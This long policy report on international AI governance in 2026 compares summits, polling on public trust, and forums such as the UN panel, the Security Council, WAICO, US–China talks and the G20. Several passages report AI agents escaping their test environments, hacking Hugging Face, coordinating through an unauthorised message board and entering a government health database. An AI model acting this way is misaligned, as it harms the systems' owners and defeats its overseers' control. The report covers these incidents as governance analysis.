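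The Global AI Impact Commons is more concrete. A summit working group created this online collection of AI projects that have already helped people such as farmers, students or patients. It opened with more than 80 examples from over 30 countries, according to The Tribune's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026). Each entry uses a standard format to list the project's results, its partners and the technical, financial and human resources needed to copy it.

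One entry describes Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms. The system needs only modest resources, and several African countries share India's common law tradition, so officials there can judge fairly quickly whether it might suit their courts. Singh and colleagues report that African pilots are already under way, but they don't say whether the Commons led to these pilots or only recorded them.

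A collection like this could save a government from paying for a project that has failed elsewhere, but only if it includes failures. If ten countries try a tool and it works in two, a collection of successes would show only those two, and another government might expect the tool to work almost everywhere. Singh and colleagues recommend adding projects that failed, harmed users or closed, and warn that the Commons needs a permanent institution and stable funding to keep its entries accurate. In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) are mainly concerned with who governs shared resources. Communities that contribute open data or software may get nothing back when large AI companies use it, and the declaration contains no firm commitment to prevent this.

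Chandrasekhar and Ávila also compare the declaration with recent trade agreements, such as those the United States made with India and Indonesia. They say these agreements oblige governments to let data flow freely and to protect trade secrets more strictly, without any real commitment to share technology. Both writers work for organisations that promote open knowledge, and other experts might see more benefit in free data flows. But a binding trade agreement would normally prevail over a voluntary charter if the two conflicted.

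In New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, South Centre reports. This was the largest sum proposed there for closing the gap. Split equally among the 118 countries in the UN's count, it would give each about $25 million, more than three times Ethiopia's AI budget. Governments did not mention the fund in the declaration they endorsed that week.

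UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) proposes a different remedy, a global centre that would coordinate technical assistance and help transfer technology, similar to one the UN runs for climate technology. This would fit the problem better than another collection of documents, because a ministry that lacks engineers may not know which tool to look for but could ask the centre's staff.

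### What did India and Kazakhstan do next?

India used the months after the summit partly to present itself as a model for others. By October 2026 it was one of ten pilot countries in a program run with the UN agency ITU to spread practical uses of AI across the Global South. India is contributing its approach to shared computing, open datasets and public digital services, according to IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026). At a workshop that month, participants were still working out a roadmap and the requirements for a common testing environment. India was therefore offering its experience, with no announcement that other countries could use its chips.

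The Indian government was also reconsidering its domestic AI rules. It had relied on guidelines, but by September it was saying that the country might need a dedicated law, according to *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026). Pattanaik wants India to adopt the EU's method of matching rules to risks and to hold the state to the same standard as business.

In May 2026 Kazakhstan launched a UNESCO assessment of its own readiness for AI, which is meant to help governments put the agency's recommendation on AI ethics into practice, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). This looks like a sensible choice, because the country scores 88 for policy capacity but only 37 for resilience. It has plans for AI and now needs to know whether its institutions can cope with the consequences.

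The two countries' choices fit their levels of readiness, but neither is clear evidence of what the declaration achieved. UNESCO adopted its recommendation in 2021, and ITU's program is separate from the summits. As a host, India also had reasons to stay visible.

Even India's readiness has limits. The country produces nearly 20% of the world's data but has only about 3% of data centre capacity, and most of its data centres are in cities short of water, as Singh and colleagues note. The government's target of 100,000 AI chips by the end of 2026 would increase computing power without solving the water problem. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for most nations, but that they needn't depend on the United States or China either.

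### Can summits raise readiness?

The indexes contain an association between readiness and participation, but this doesn't establish that summits raise readiness, because countries with capable ministries are more likely to attend and would probably have kept improving anyway. The IMF's index also uses data from 2023, and the first summit took place in November of that year, so the index has almost no data from after the summit.

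Another problem with the Oxford Insights index is that it counts international cooperation as part of policy capacity, so a government might raise its score by joining a forum even if its schools, laboratories and regulators stayed the same. When Oxford Insights researchers explained India's position, they also highlighted the country's role as host of the 2026 summit.

A similar difficulty arises with a World Bank blog post about countries that score higher on the IMF index than their economies would predict. It finds that regulation explains more of this gap than any other factor. But regulation and ethics make up a quarter of the IMF score, so a country with good laws would score above expectations even if those laws had no effect on how anyone used AI. Better regulation may well help a country adopt AI, but this finding doesn't show that it does.

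As with the companies' promises, a fairer test would compare endorsers with similar non-endorsers over time. For example, Bangladesh, ranked 75th, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, while Ghana, ranked 78th, did not. Researchers would need several dozen such pairs and an index whose method stays fixed. Signing does not guarantee that a country uses the Commons or receives computing time, so researchers would learn even more by recording which governments did.

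## Do international agreements affect public trust in AI?

The theme of Switzerland's 2027 summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", but earlier summits had little visible effect on public opinion. In the summer of 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was the same in June 2026, after four summits, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. Surveys in other countries also show no clear sign that international agreements have increased trust in AI, although they were not designed to measure such an effect.

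### Four kinds of trust

People can trust an AI system but not the company that makes it, or trust neither and still expect their government to keep both under control.

- AI systems: whether a system works well enough to rely on. For example, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans how much of the time they can trust information generated by AI.
- AI companies: whether they behave responsibly. In September 2026, 24% of Americans had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies and 74% had little or none, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
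- One's own government: whether it can make sensible rules and enforce them. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered American voters lack confidence in the federal government to do this, about the same as in 2023.
- International bodies: whether they can control a technology that crosses borders. Pollsters rarely ask about this, and they don't appear to have asked about the AI summits or the G7 at all.

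An agreement could raise one kind of trust and lower another. If a regulator fined a developer for breaking a promise, people might trust the regulator more and the developer less.

More trust in AI isn't always better. If an AI system gives a wrong answer one time in ten, someone who checks the important answers can still benefit from it, but someone who trusts it completely will act on every mistake. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries on behalf of the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a firm that advises businesses on AI. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, but 66% relied on AI output without checking it and 56% were making mistakes at work because of AI, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*.

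Many people already rely on AI more than they should, regardless of how much they say they trust it. A summit that increased their trust without making AI more reliable would do harm. The logo that companies receive for filing a Hiroshima report creates a small risk of this, because the OECD does not check their answers.

### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

The most detailed international figures come from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a 25-country survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and in March it asked 3,605 Americans the questions on regulation. It asked how much people trusted four governments or organisations "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The table gives the median, or middle,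 country's result for each answer.

| Regulator | A lot of or some trust | Not too much or none | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 12% |
| EU | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 11% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

The EU is the only international body on the list, and it can pass laws and fine companies, so its result is weak evidence about trust in voluntary declarations. But people can evidently trust a regulator other than their own government. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own country (44%). In Nigeria, 46% trusted their own country, while 79% trusted the United States and the same share trusted China. People gave these answers more than a year before the US government cut off foreign users' access to two frontier models, which may have changed opinions of the United States.

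All seven G7 governments have backed the same code of conduct since 2023, but the share of people who trusted their own country ranged from 37% in Italy to 70% in Germany. The median for the G7 countries was 47%, compared with 55% for the other 18. Hosting a summit made no obvious difference. The United Kingdom and South Korea had both hosted one and were close to the overall median, while India scored highest, at 89%, a year before its own summit. Countries differ in too many other ways for these comparisons to be conclusive, but they don't suggest that shared commitments or summits have a large effect on trust.

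Other attitudes seem to matter far more to public trust. In Greece, 51% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who were mainly concerned. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In most countries, supporters of the governing party were also more trusting. Answers to questions about AI regulation may therefore partly reflect people's opinion of a government, which a declaration on AI is unlikely to change.

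The wording of the question also matters. *Public Opinion*, from Stanford University's HAI research institute, puts Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI responsibly at 31%, the lowest of any country in that survey. The average was 54%, and Singapore was at 81%. In Pew's survey, the US was at 44%, and five countries scored lower. "Government" may remind people of the current president more than "the United States" does, and a government can regulate AI effectively without regulating it responsibly. The two surveys also used different samples, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

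### Do people want international rules?

Gillespie and colleagues finished their survey in January 2025, after the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits but before the Paris one. The New Times describes the results as a public mandate for both national and international regulation, since 70% of respondents thought regulation was needed. Only 43% thought existing rules were adequate, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*. These answers support the aim of an international agreement on AI, but they are much weaker evidence of whether people would trust the governments that negotiated it or care whether it was binding.

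Two newer surveys cover general attitudes to AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth in a yearly series, found that people across 32 countries were about as excited as nervous, and that increasingly the same people were both. Excitement was more common in Asia and Latin America, and nervousness in Europe and North America. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's September 2026 finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

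Familiarity with AI therefore doesn't necessarily make a country less worried. But Pew found that within many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Pew's results, but not Gallup's, could support a government's plan to reassure the public by telling people more about AI.

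### How much depends on the question?

American polls from 2026 show how much a question's wording can change the result. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, the University of Chicago's research organisation. The table compares this poll with Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. It also compares two questions about regulation, the second from Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

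| Subject | Poll and choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI overall | Pew, June: more concerned, more excited or equally both | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% both |
| AI overall | Quinnipiac, September: more harm or more good in daily life | 53% harm, 34% good |
| Pace | AP-NORC, September: too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Pace | Pew, February: similar choices, plus "not sure" | 63% too fast, 19% about right, 2% too slow, 16% not sure |
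| Rules | Quinnipiac, September: independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Rules | Rutgers: strict regulation because of risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% strict, 25% minimal |

Offering a middle answer makes the public look much less enthusiastic about AI. In Pew's poll, which offered one, almost six people were mainly concerned for each one who was mainly excited. In Quinnipiac's, which did not, about three people expected more harm for every two who expected more good. When people were asked about the pace of AI, the "not sure" option seems to have attracted those who would otherwise have answered "about right" or "too slow", and hardly anyone who thought AI was moving too fast. The polls were seven months apart, so opinions may also have changed a little.

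The 27-point gap on rules is harder to explain. Both questions mention a drawback, either slower development or less innovation. But someone who wants moderate rules can easily support independent safety standards, while neither "strict" nor "minimal" describes their view well. Campaigners for tough rules will quote the 86% and opponents will prefer the 59%, although both are majorities.

Quinnipiac also found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A person could be somewhat concerned about this and still think it very unlikely. In the same polling, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents doing so on their own.

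The wording of a survey question affects the size of the negative majority more than whether there is one. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for the research publication Our World in Data and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a random sample.

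### From agreement to trust

Supporters could argue that international agreements build public trust in AI in four steps: governments agree on rules, someone visibly enforces them, AI does less harm, and people come to trust it more.

An agreement can affect public trust only if people know it exists. Bogen and colleagues found that even people who work in or around AI often know little about the Hiroshima reporting framework. If one adult in ten heard about a summit declaration, and hearing about it made those people 10 percentage points more likely to trust AI regulation, trust in the whole population would rise by one point. That is well within AP-NORC's margin of error of 2.9 points, so a normal poll would miss the effect even if it were real.

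National regulators and the EU enforce AI rules, so they would probably get the credit for enforcement, rather than international agreements. Enforcement might also reduce trust at first, because many people would first learn that a company had broken the rules when they heard about the fine. If an agreement prevented a catastrophe, people wouldn't notice. They are more likely to judge AI by scams, bad answers or lost jobs, which a promise about frontier models does little to change.

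Surveys from before and after the first summit provide some evidence on trust, or at least on concern. In Pew's American surveys, the share of people who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, before the first summit, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. That includes the 2026 survey, which Pew ran a week after the G7's Évian summit, while Anthropic's two newest models were still offline for most users. Ipsos also found a sudden change between 2022 and 2023, which it links to the arrival of ChatGPT, and little movement afterwards.

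Among Americans polled by Gallup, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in May 2026, after two years of improving attitudes, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Pew's figures barely moved over the same period, so Gallup's are weak evidence that the first three summits improved attitudes or that the New Delhi summit worsened them. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier research, also found mixed evidence on how attitudes were changing.

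None of these surveys isolates the effect of a summit. Opinion might have become more negative without the summits, or the release of new models might have hidden an improvement.

A survey experiment could test the first two steps fairly cheaply. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about a summit declaration, about the same declaration and a fine for a company that broke it, or about something unrelated. All three groups would then answer Pew's question about trust in regulators. Comparing the first two groups would show what enforcement adds. The experiment would not show whether the effect lasts or whether AI had become safer.

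### Does talk about safety frighten people?

The timing of Americans' concern about AI doesn't fit well with the idea that summits caused it. Concern rose sharply before governments issued their warning at Bletchley Park, and it did not fall after they dropped most of the dangers from the Paris and New Delhi declarations. JD Vance's complaint in Paris about "hand-wringing" over safety fits a common worry that official warnings put people off useful technology. For example, a patient who hears governments talk about catastrophe might refuse a good diagnostic tool. But Ipsos often found worry and enthusiasm in the same people.

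The opposite view is that people lose trust when officials and companies ignore risks the public can see. Roser argues that the industry must take public concerns much more seriously if it wants to earn trust. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% of Americans thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, so a government that talks about safety is at least addressing a public concern. But the poll doesn't show that guardrails would make people trust AI, and the flat Pew figures support this view no more than the other one.

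The public was already worried, so leaving risks out of a declaration is unlikely to reassure many people. Accurate warnings can be worth giving even if they make people trust AI less, because some AI systems don't deserve trust. The case against warnings is strongest when they exaggerate the danger or are too vague for people to tell a risky system from a safe one.

### Has anyone asked the public?

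Before the Paris summit, the organisers let people propose ideas online and vote on them. More than 10,000 people took part in late 2024, and about 200 expert and civil society organisations contributed separately. The participants volunteered, so their views may not be representative. It is also hard to tell what the consultation changed, because governments did not attribute any of the six priorities in the Paris statement to it and officials could have chosen the same ones without it.

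Civil society groups had little chance to change the New Delhi declaration once the summit opened, because officials had already settled nearly all the wording. Groups that wanted changes had to persuade a government or a working group well before then. The declaration leaves out human rights and market concentration, which such groups often raise, and no civil society organisation is among its endorsers.

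Charities that can't afford to become large sponsors of the Geneva summit will need an invitation to its core event. The organisers could partly make up for this by publishing the main proposals from outside groups and explaining why they accepted or rejected each one.

Polls also reach people who would never answer a consultation. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten American adults think it is extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control, while only about half say the same about promoting innovation. The New Delhi declaration, which the US government endorsed, promotes innovation but does not mention loss of human control.

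## Would the United Nations, a smaller group or talks between the United States and China work better?

Each of these would do some jobs better than the AI summits and the G7, but none would do all of them better. The United Nations can include every country, but the United States rejects UN control over AI. A coalition of democracies could agree on more, but it would leave out China. Together, the United States and China could restrain most of the leading AI developers, but after two meetings of their presidents in the autumn of 2026 they had put very little in writing.

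Four tests help to compare these designs: whether the states that matter most for the risk take part, whether other countries accept the result, how fast the forum works, and whether anyone can verify and enforce its decisions. Their importance depends on the task. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global problems by whose effort determines the outcome. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, whereas smallpox remained a threat until every country controlled it.

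AI poses both kinds of problem. If one institute publishes a good test for dangerous abilities, the others can copy it. But if nine of ten developers hold back models that could help people build weapons, and the tenth puts a similar one online, anyone can download it.

### What can the UN's panel and Dialogue do?

UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, and the General Assembly set the rules for both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They publish a yearly report that reviews existing research without recommending particular policies. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. The panel and the dialogue deal only with civilian AI.

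The Dialogue held an opening session in New York in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, and its first full meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Under its rules, two chairs summarise the discussion, so governments don't have to negotiate a text. This lets them speak more freely, but it also means that even a successful meeting creates no commitments.

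The panel can work fairly quickly. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. By September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel had published an account of how the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Such accounts are useful to governments that cannot test models themselves. But the panel cannot demand a company's records, so it depends on what developers and victims disclose.

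The US government objects to the whole approach. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council in 2025 that his government would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's president, Xi Jinping.

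China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing technology. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, repeated this on 24 November and warned against technological barriers and "bloc confrontation", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). China has good reasons to prefer the UN, since it has a veto in the Security Council and many members of the General Assembly share its wish for easier access to technology. Its support has also required few concessions so far, because American opposition makes a strong UN body unlikely. A harder test of that support would be whether China let foreign inspectors into its developers' data centres.

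António Guterres, who steps down as UN Secretary-General at the end of 2026, asked governments on 24 November to agree on common baselines for frontier models, shared methods of verifying risks and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues at CAIDP, which campaigns for binding rules, argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that the choice of his successor is critical for AI governance. A new Secretary-General can propose an oversight body, but member states would have to create it, pay for it and let its inspectors in.

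### What happened at the Security Council?

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biology and chemistry easier to obtain. If so, frontier models are a matter of international security, which is the Council's responsibility.

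Four outside speakers briefed the members. Their proposals, as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), included the following:

- Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and international agreements on making AI safe by design.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities.
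- Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify commitments.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted developers to share full records of what their agents had done.

All four also wanted better reporting of incidents. This is probably the easiest proposal to agree on, because a company can report an accident without giving up a model. Amodei's proposed ban would add less than it seems to, because the Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited states from developing biological weapons by any means since 1975. But the convention has no inspectors, so a new ban would help mainly if it came with the verification he also proposed.

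Bengio went further than the executives and called for licensing of frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

The governments were much further apart. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Fu accused major powers of using their lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reported that Russia's representative thought each state should decide how to keep AI under human control. On that point Russia was closer to the United States than to China.

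The meeting was a briefing, so members did not vote on a resolution. The Security Council might pass a binding resolution that dealt only with threats from non-state groups, as its 2004 resolution on weapons of mass destruction did. Such a resolution could, for example, require every state to stop terrorist groups from stealing model weights. But the United States, China and Russia could each veto any resolution that limited their own developers.

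### Who backed the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models"?

Two days before the Council met, leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A day later, the total had risen to 21 countries, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

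The backers want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Ministers at Seoul had planned to define such thresholds but not to set out what governments would do when a model crossed one.

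The appeal's original backers include neither the United States nor China, and Canada and Germany are the only G7 countries among them, so they control few of the models they are worried about. But because Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan are also backers, opponents can't easily dismiss the appeal as a Western project.

### What does the Council of Europe's convention require?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is binding, but its rules mainly protect people's rights. States that ratify it must make sure public bodies, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have procedures for assessing and reducing risks throughout a system's life, and give people a way to complain if a system seriously affects their rights. They must also consider whether any uses need a moratorium or ban.

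For other private companies, each state can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". The convention applies in full when a city uses AI to sort benefit claims, but when a bank uses a similar system to sort loan applications, the protection depends more on what the state has chosen.

The convention has three important exemptions:

- States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law.
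- National defence is outside its scope.
- It does not cover research on systems that nobody is using yet, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exemption matters most for frontier models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so lawyers could argue over whether the convention would have covered the test.

Ten parties, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, signed the Council of Europe's AI convention when it opened for signature in September 2024. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and it was not yet in force in February 2026. China did not take part in the negotiations.

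Once in force, the convention would still rely on national authorities. States must set up independent oversight at home and report to one another, but no international body can fine them. The convention is much better suited to protecting individuals from biased or unaccountable systems than to handling an emergency involving a frontier model.

### Should democracies go ahead without China?

Supporters of a coalition of democracies think it could act sooner and demand more. The United States has most of the leading developers, and its allies make essential chipmaking equipment. Some of these countries could share dangerous test results through intelligence channels, as Canada and the UK plan to do. The coalition could also let other countries buy its chips and models if they accept the same safety tests.

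Some leading developers favour a version of this. Demis Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulating AI in the summer of 2026. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body, but not on how large a role the US government should have. All three run companies with large American operations, so a US-led body would probably suit them better than one in which China had equal weight.

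The economist William Nordhaus made a similar case about climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). He found that a small tariff on non-members could persuade many countries to join. In an AI club, the penalty for staying out would be losing access to models or chips.

Suppose a country that joins the club loses 3 points from the safety tests and gains 5 from access to the club's models, leaving it 2 points better off. If China offers a free open model that provides 4 of those 5 points, joining adds only 1 point of access for the same 3-point loss, so the country stays out. Good open models from China therefore weaken the club even if Chinese developers never break any of its rules.

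The objection that a coalition would exclude China is partly practical. Fu also argues that exclusive "small circles" would split technical standards and create security risks, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). China has an obvious interest in opposing a club designed partly to limit its influence, but incompatible safety tests would be a real problem.

The US order of June 2026 gave allies another reason to hesitate, because a club that offers access as a reward depends on the United States continuing to provide that access.

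### What is China's new AI organisation?

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it is based. The founding members include China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China has since invited more countries to join.

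As China's state news agency, Xinhua presents WAICO as a success. It reports that the organisation aims to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims are broad and include no inspections or penalties. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. That gives the organisation some standing beyond China's closest partners.

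Joining WAICO does not force a country to take China's side on everything. Kazakhstan, a founding member, backed the Call for Control two months later. For a country with few engineers or computers, WAICO could be more useful than New Delhi's charter on access, which has no budget, if China supplied training, open models and computing time through it. WAICO seems less suited to restraining Chinese developers, because China hosts it and would have the most influence over it.

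### What have the United States and China agreed?

Before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026) urged them to put the threat from frontier AI at the top of their agenda. After the meeting, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

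| Reported agreement | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI and an incident channel (September) | The US announcement |
| The two countries need some "joint guardrails" (November) | Trump's remarks, without details |
| AI should stay "always under human control" (November) | China's account of the talks |
| Humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI (November) | Remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but no written statement released after the talks |

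The last promise could be the most important, but it is the least well documented. Officials can't easily hold the other side to wording that neither government has published. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House put in writing that Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrower, but both governments could point to its wording.

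The incident channel could help even if the two governments agree on nothing else. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, China might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. American officials could quickly call to explain that a test had gone wrong and pass on the details needed to stop the agent.

But such a call works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The US government also has to know about the incident. Australia's government learned only months later that an OpenAI agent had got into one of its health databases. A channel between governments therefore needs a domestic rule requiring developers to report incidents within hours or days.

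### Could either country check the other's promises?

A promise to hold back dangerous models would need verification, as in the game of restraint. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed checking large training runs in three steps:

1. Governments track who owns advanced AI chips, so that nobody can secretly collect thousands of them.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is working on, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later.
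3. The developer keeps enough information about its training runs to show how it produced the model in each record.

Inspectors could catch a forbidden project by checking only a sample of a country's AI chips. Suppose the project used 5% of the chips and inspectors checked the records of 60 chosen at random. The chance of missing the project would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 5%. The roughly 95% chance of catching it would be enough to deter cheating in the earlier example.

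The weak point is the list of chips, because inspectors would never find the project if it ran on chips they didn't know about, however many others they checked. Better training methods could also let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer chips. Both governments would also have to let foreigners inspect equipment that holds their companies' most valuable secrets.

Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. They argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. The technical problems may well be easier to solve than the political problem of getting the United States and China to accept inspections. Neither government has announced that it would.

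### What is the Manchester Compact?

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group's members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that it cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

The G20's membership is useful because it includes the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, and neither would have to join a group led by the other. India, Russia, the EU and the African Union also belong. G20 members, including both leading powers, have already endorsed a set of non-binding AI principles, which they drew from those of the OECD in 2019.

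The G20 works by consensus, which makes agreement difficult. The US government would probably resist anything that looked like global governance, and China would resist intrusive checks. Members could most easily agree that humans must stay in control of AI, which Chinese and American officials have both supported in some form. They would find it harder to agree on who performs the independent checks and whether a developer must let the inspectors in.

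Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This could help Britain fit its law to other countries' rules. But Britain may also have to ask others in the negotiations to accept duties it has not yet imposed on its own developers.

### Is it better to have several forums?

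Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) that a loose set of overlapping institutions can work better than one comprehensive body. Governments can move ahead on subjects where they agree, and try different rules where they are unsure. If one forum gets stuck, the others can carry on. Their argument fits AI in 2026 quite well, because the United States and China could set up an incident channel in the same month that they clashed at the Security Council.

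The main objection is that states choose whichever forum suits them. In *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued that powerful states benefit from fragmented international law because they can leave a forum where weaker states have organised against them. A weaker state such as Kenya can't make the United States or China attend a meeting. The United States can reject the UN and deal with its allies or with China directly, and China can praise the UN while building an organisation in Shanghai.

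A single AI body would not necessarily be better. In *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp found that centralised institutions can be more efficient and carry more political weight, but can also be slow and hard to change. They warned that locking in a badly designed institution could be worse than fragmentation. For example, a body designed in 2023 around chatbots might have had no procedure for agents that break into other companies' systems.

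If all the forums used the same incident categories, developers and officials would avoid some duplicated work, as they would if national rules were similar. States could still choose the forum they preferred.

### Which forum fits which task?

| Design | States that matter most | Acceptance by others | Speed | Checks and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | China in favour, United States opposed to UN control | High, since every country has a seat | 22 months from agreement to the first full meeting | None |
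| Security Council | Both, each with a veto | Binding on all, though some resent the vetoes | Can meet within days | Sanctions, if nobody vetoes them |
| Council of Europe convention | United States signed, China absent | Mainly Europe and its partners | Not in force after 17 months | National oversight and reports |
| Coalition of democracies | United States if willing, not China | Contested by those outside | Probably fast | Potentially strong, through regulators and access to chips |
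| WAICO | China, not the United States | 29 founding members | A year from proposal to signing | None in its reported aims |
| US–China talks | Both | Others have no say | Fast when leaders want a deal | None so far |
| G20 | Both | Large economies, with few poor countries | One main summit a year | Left to members |

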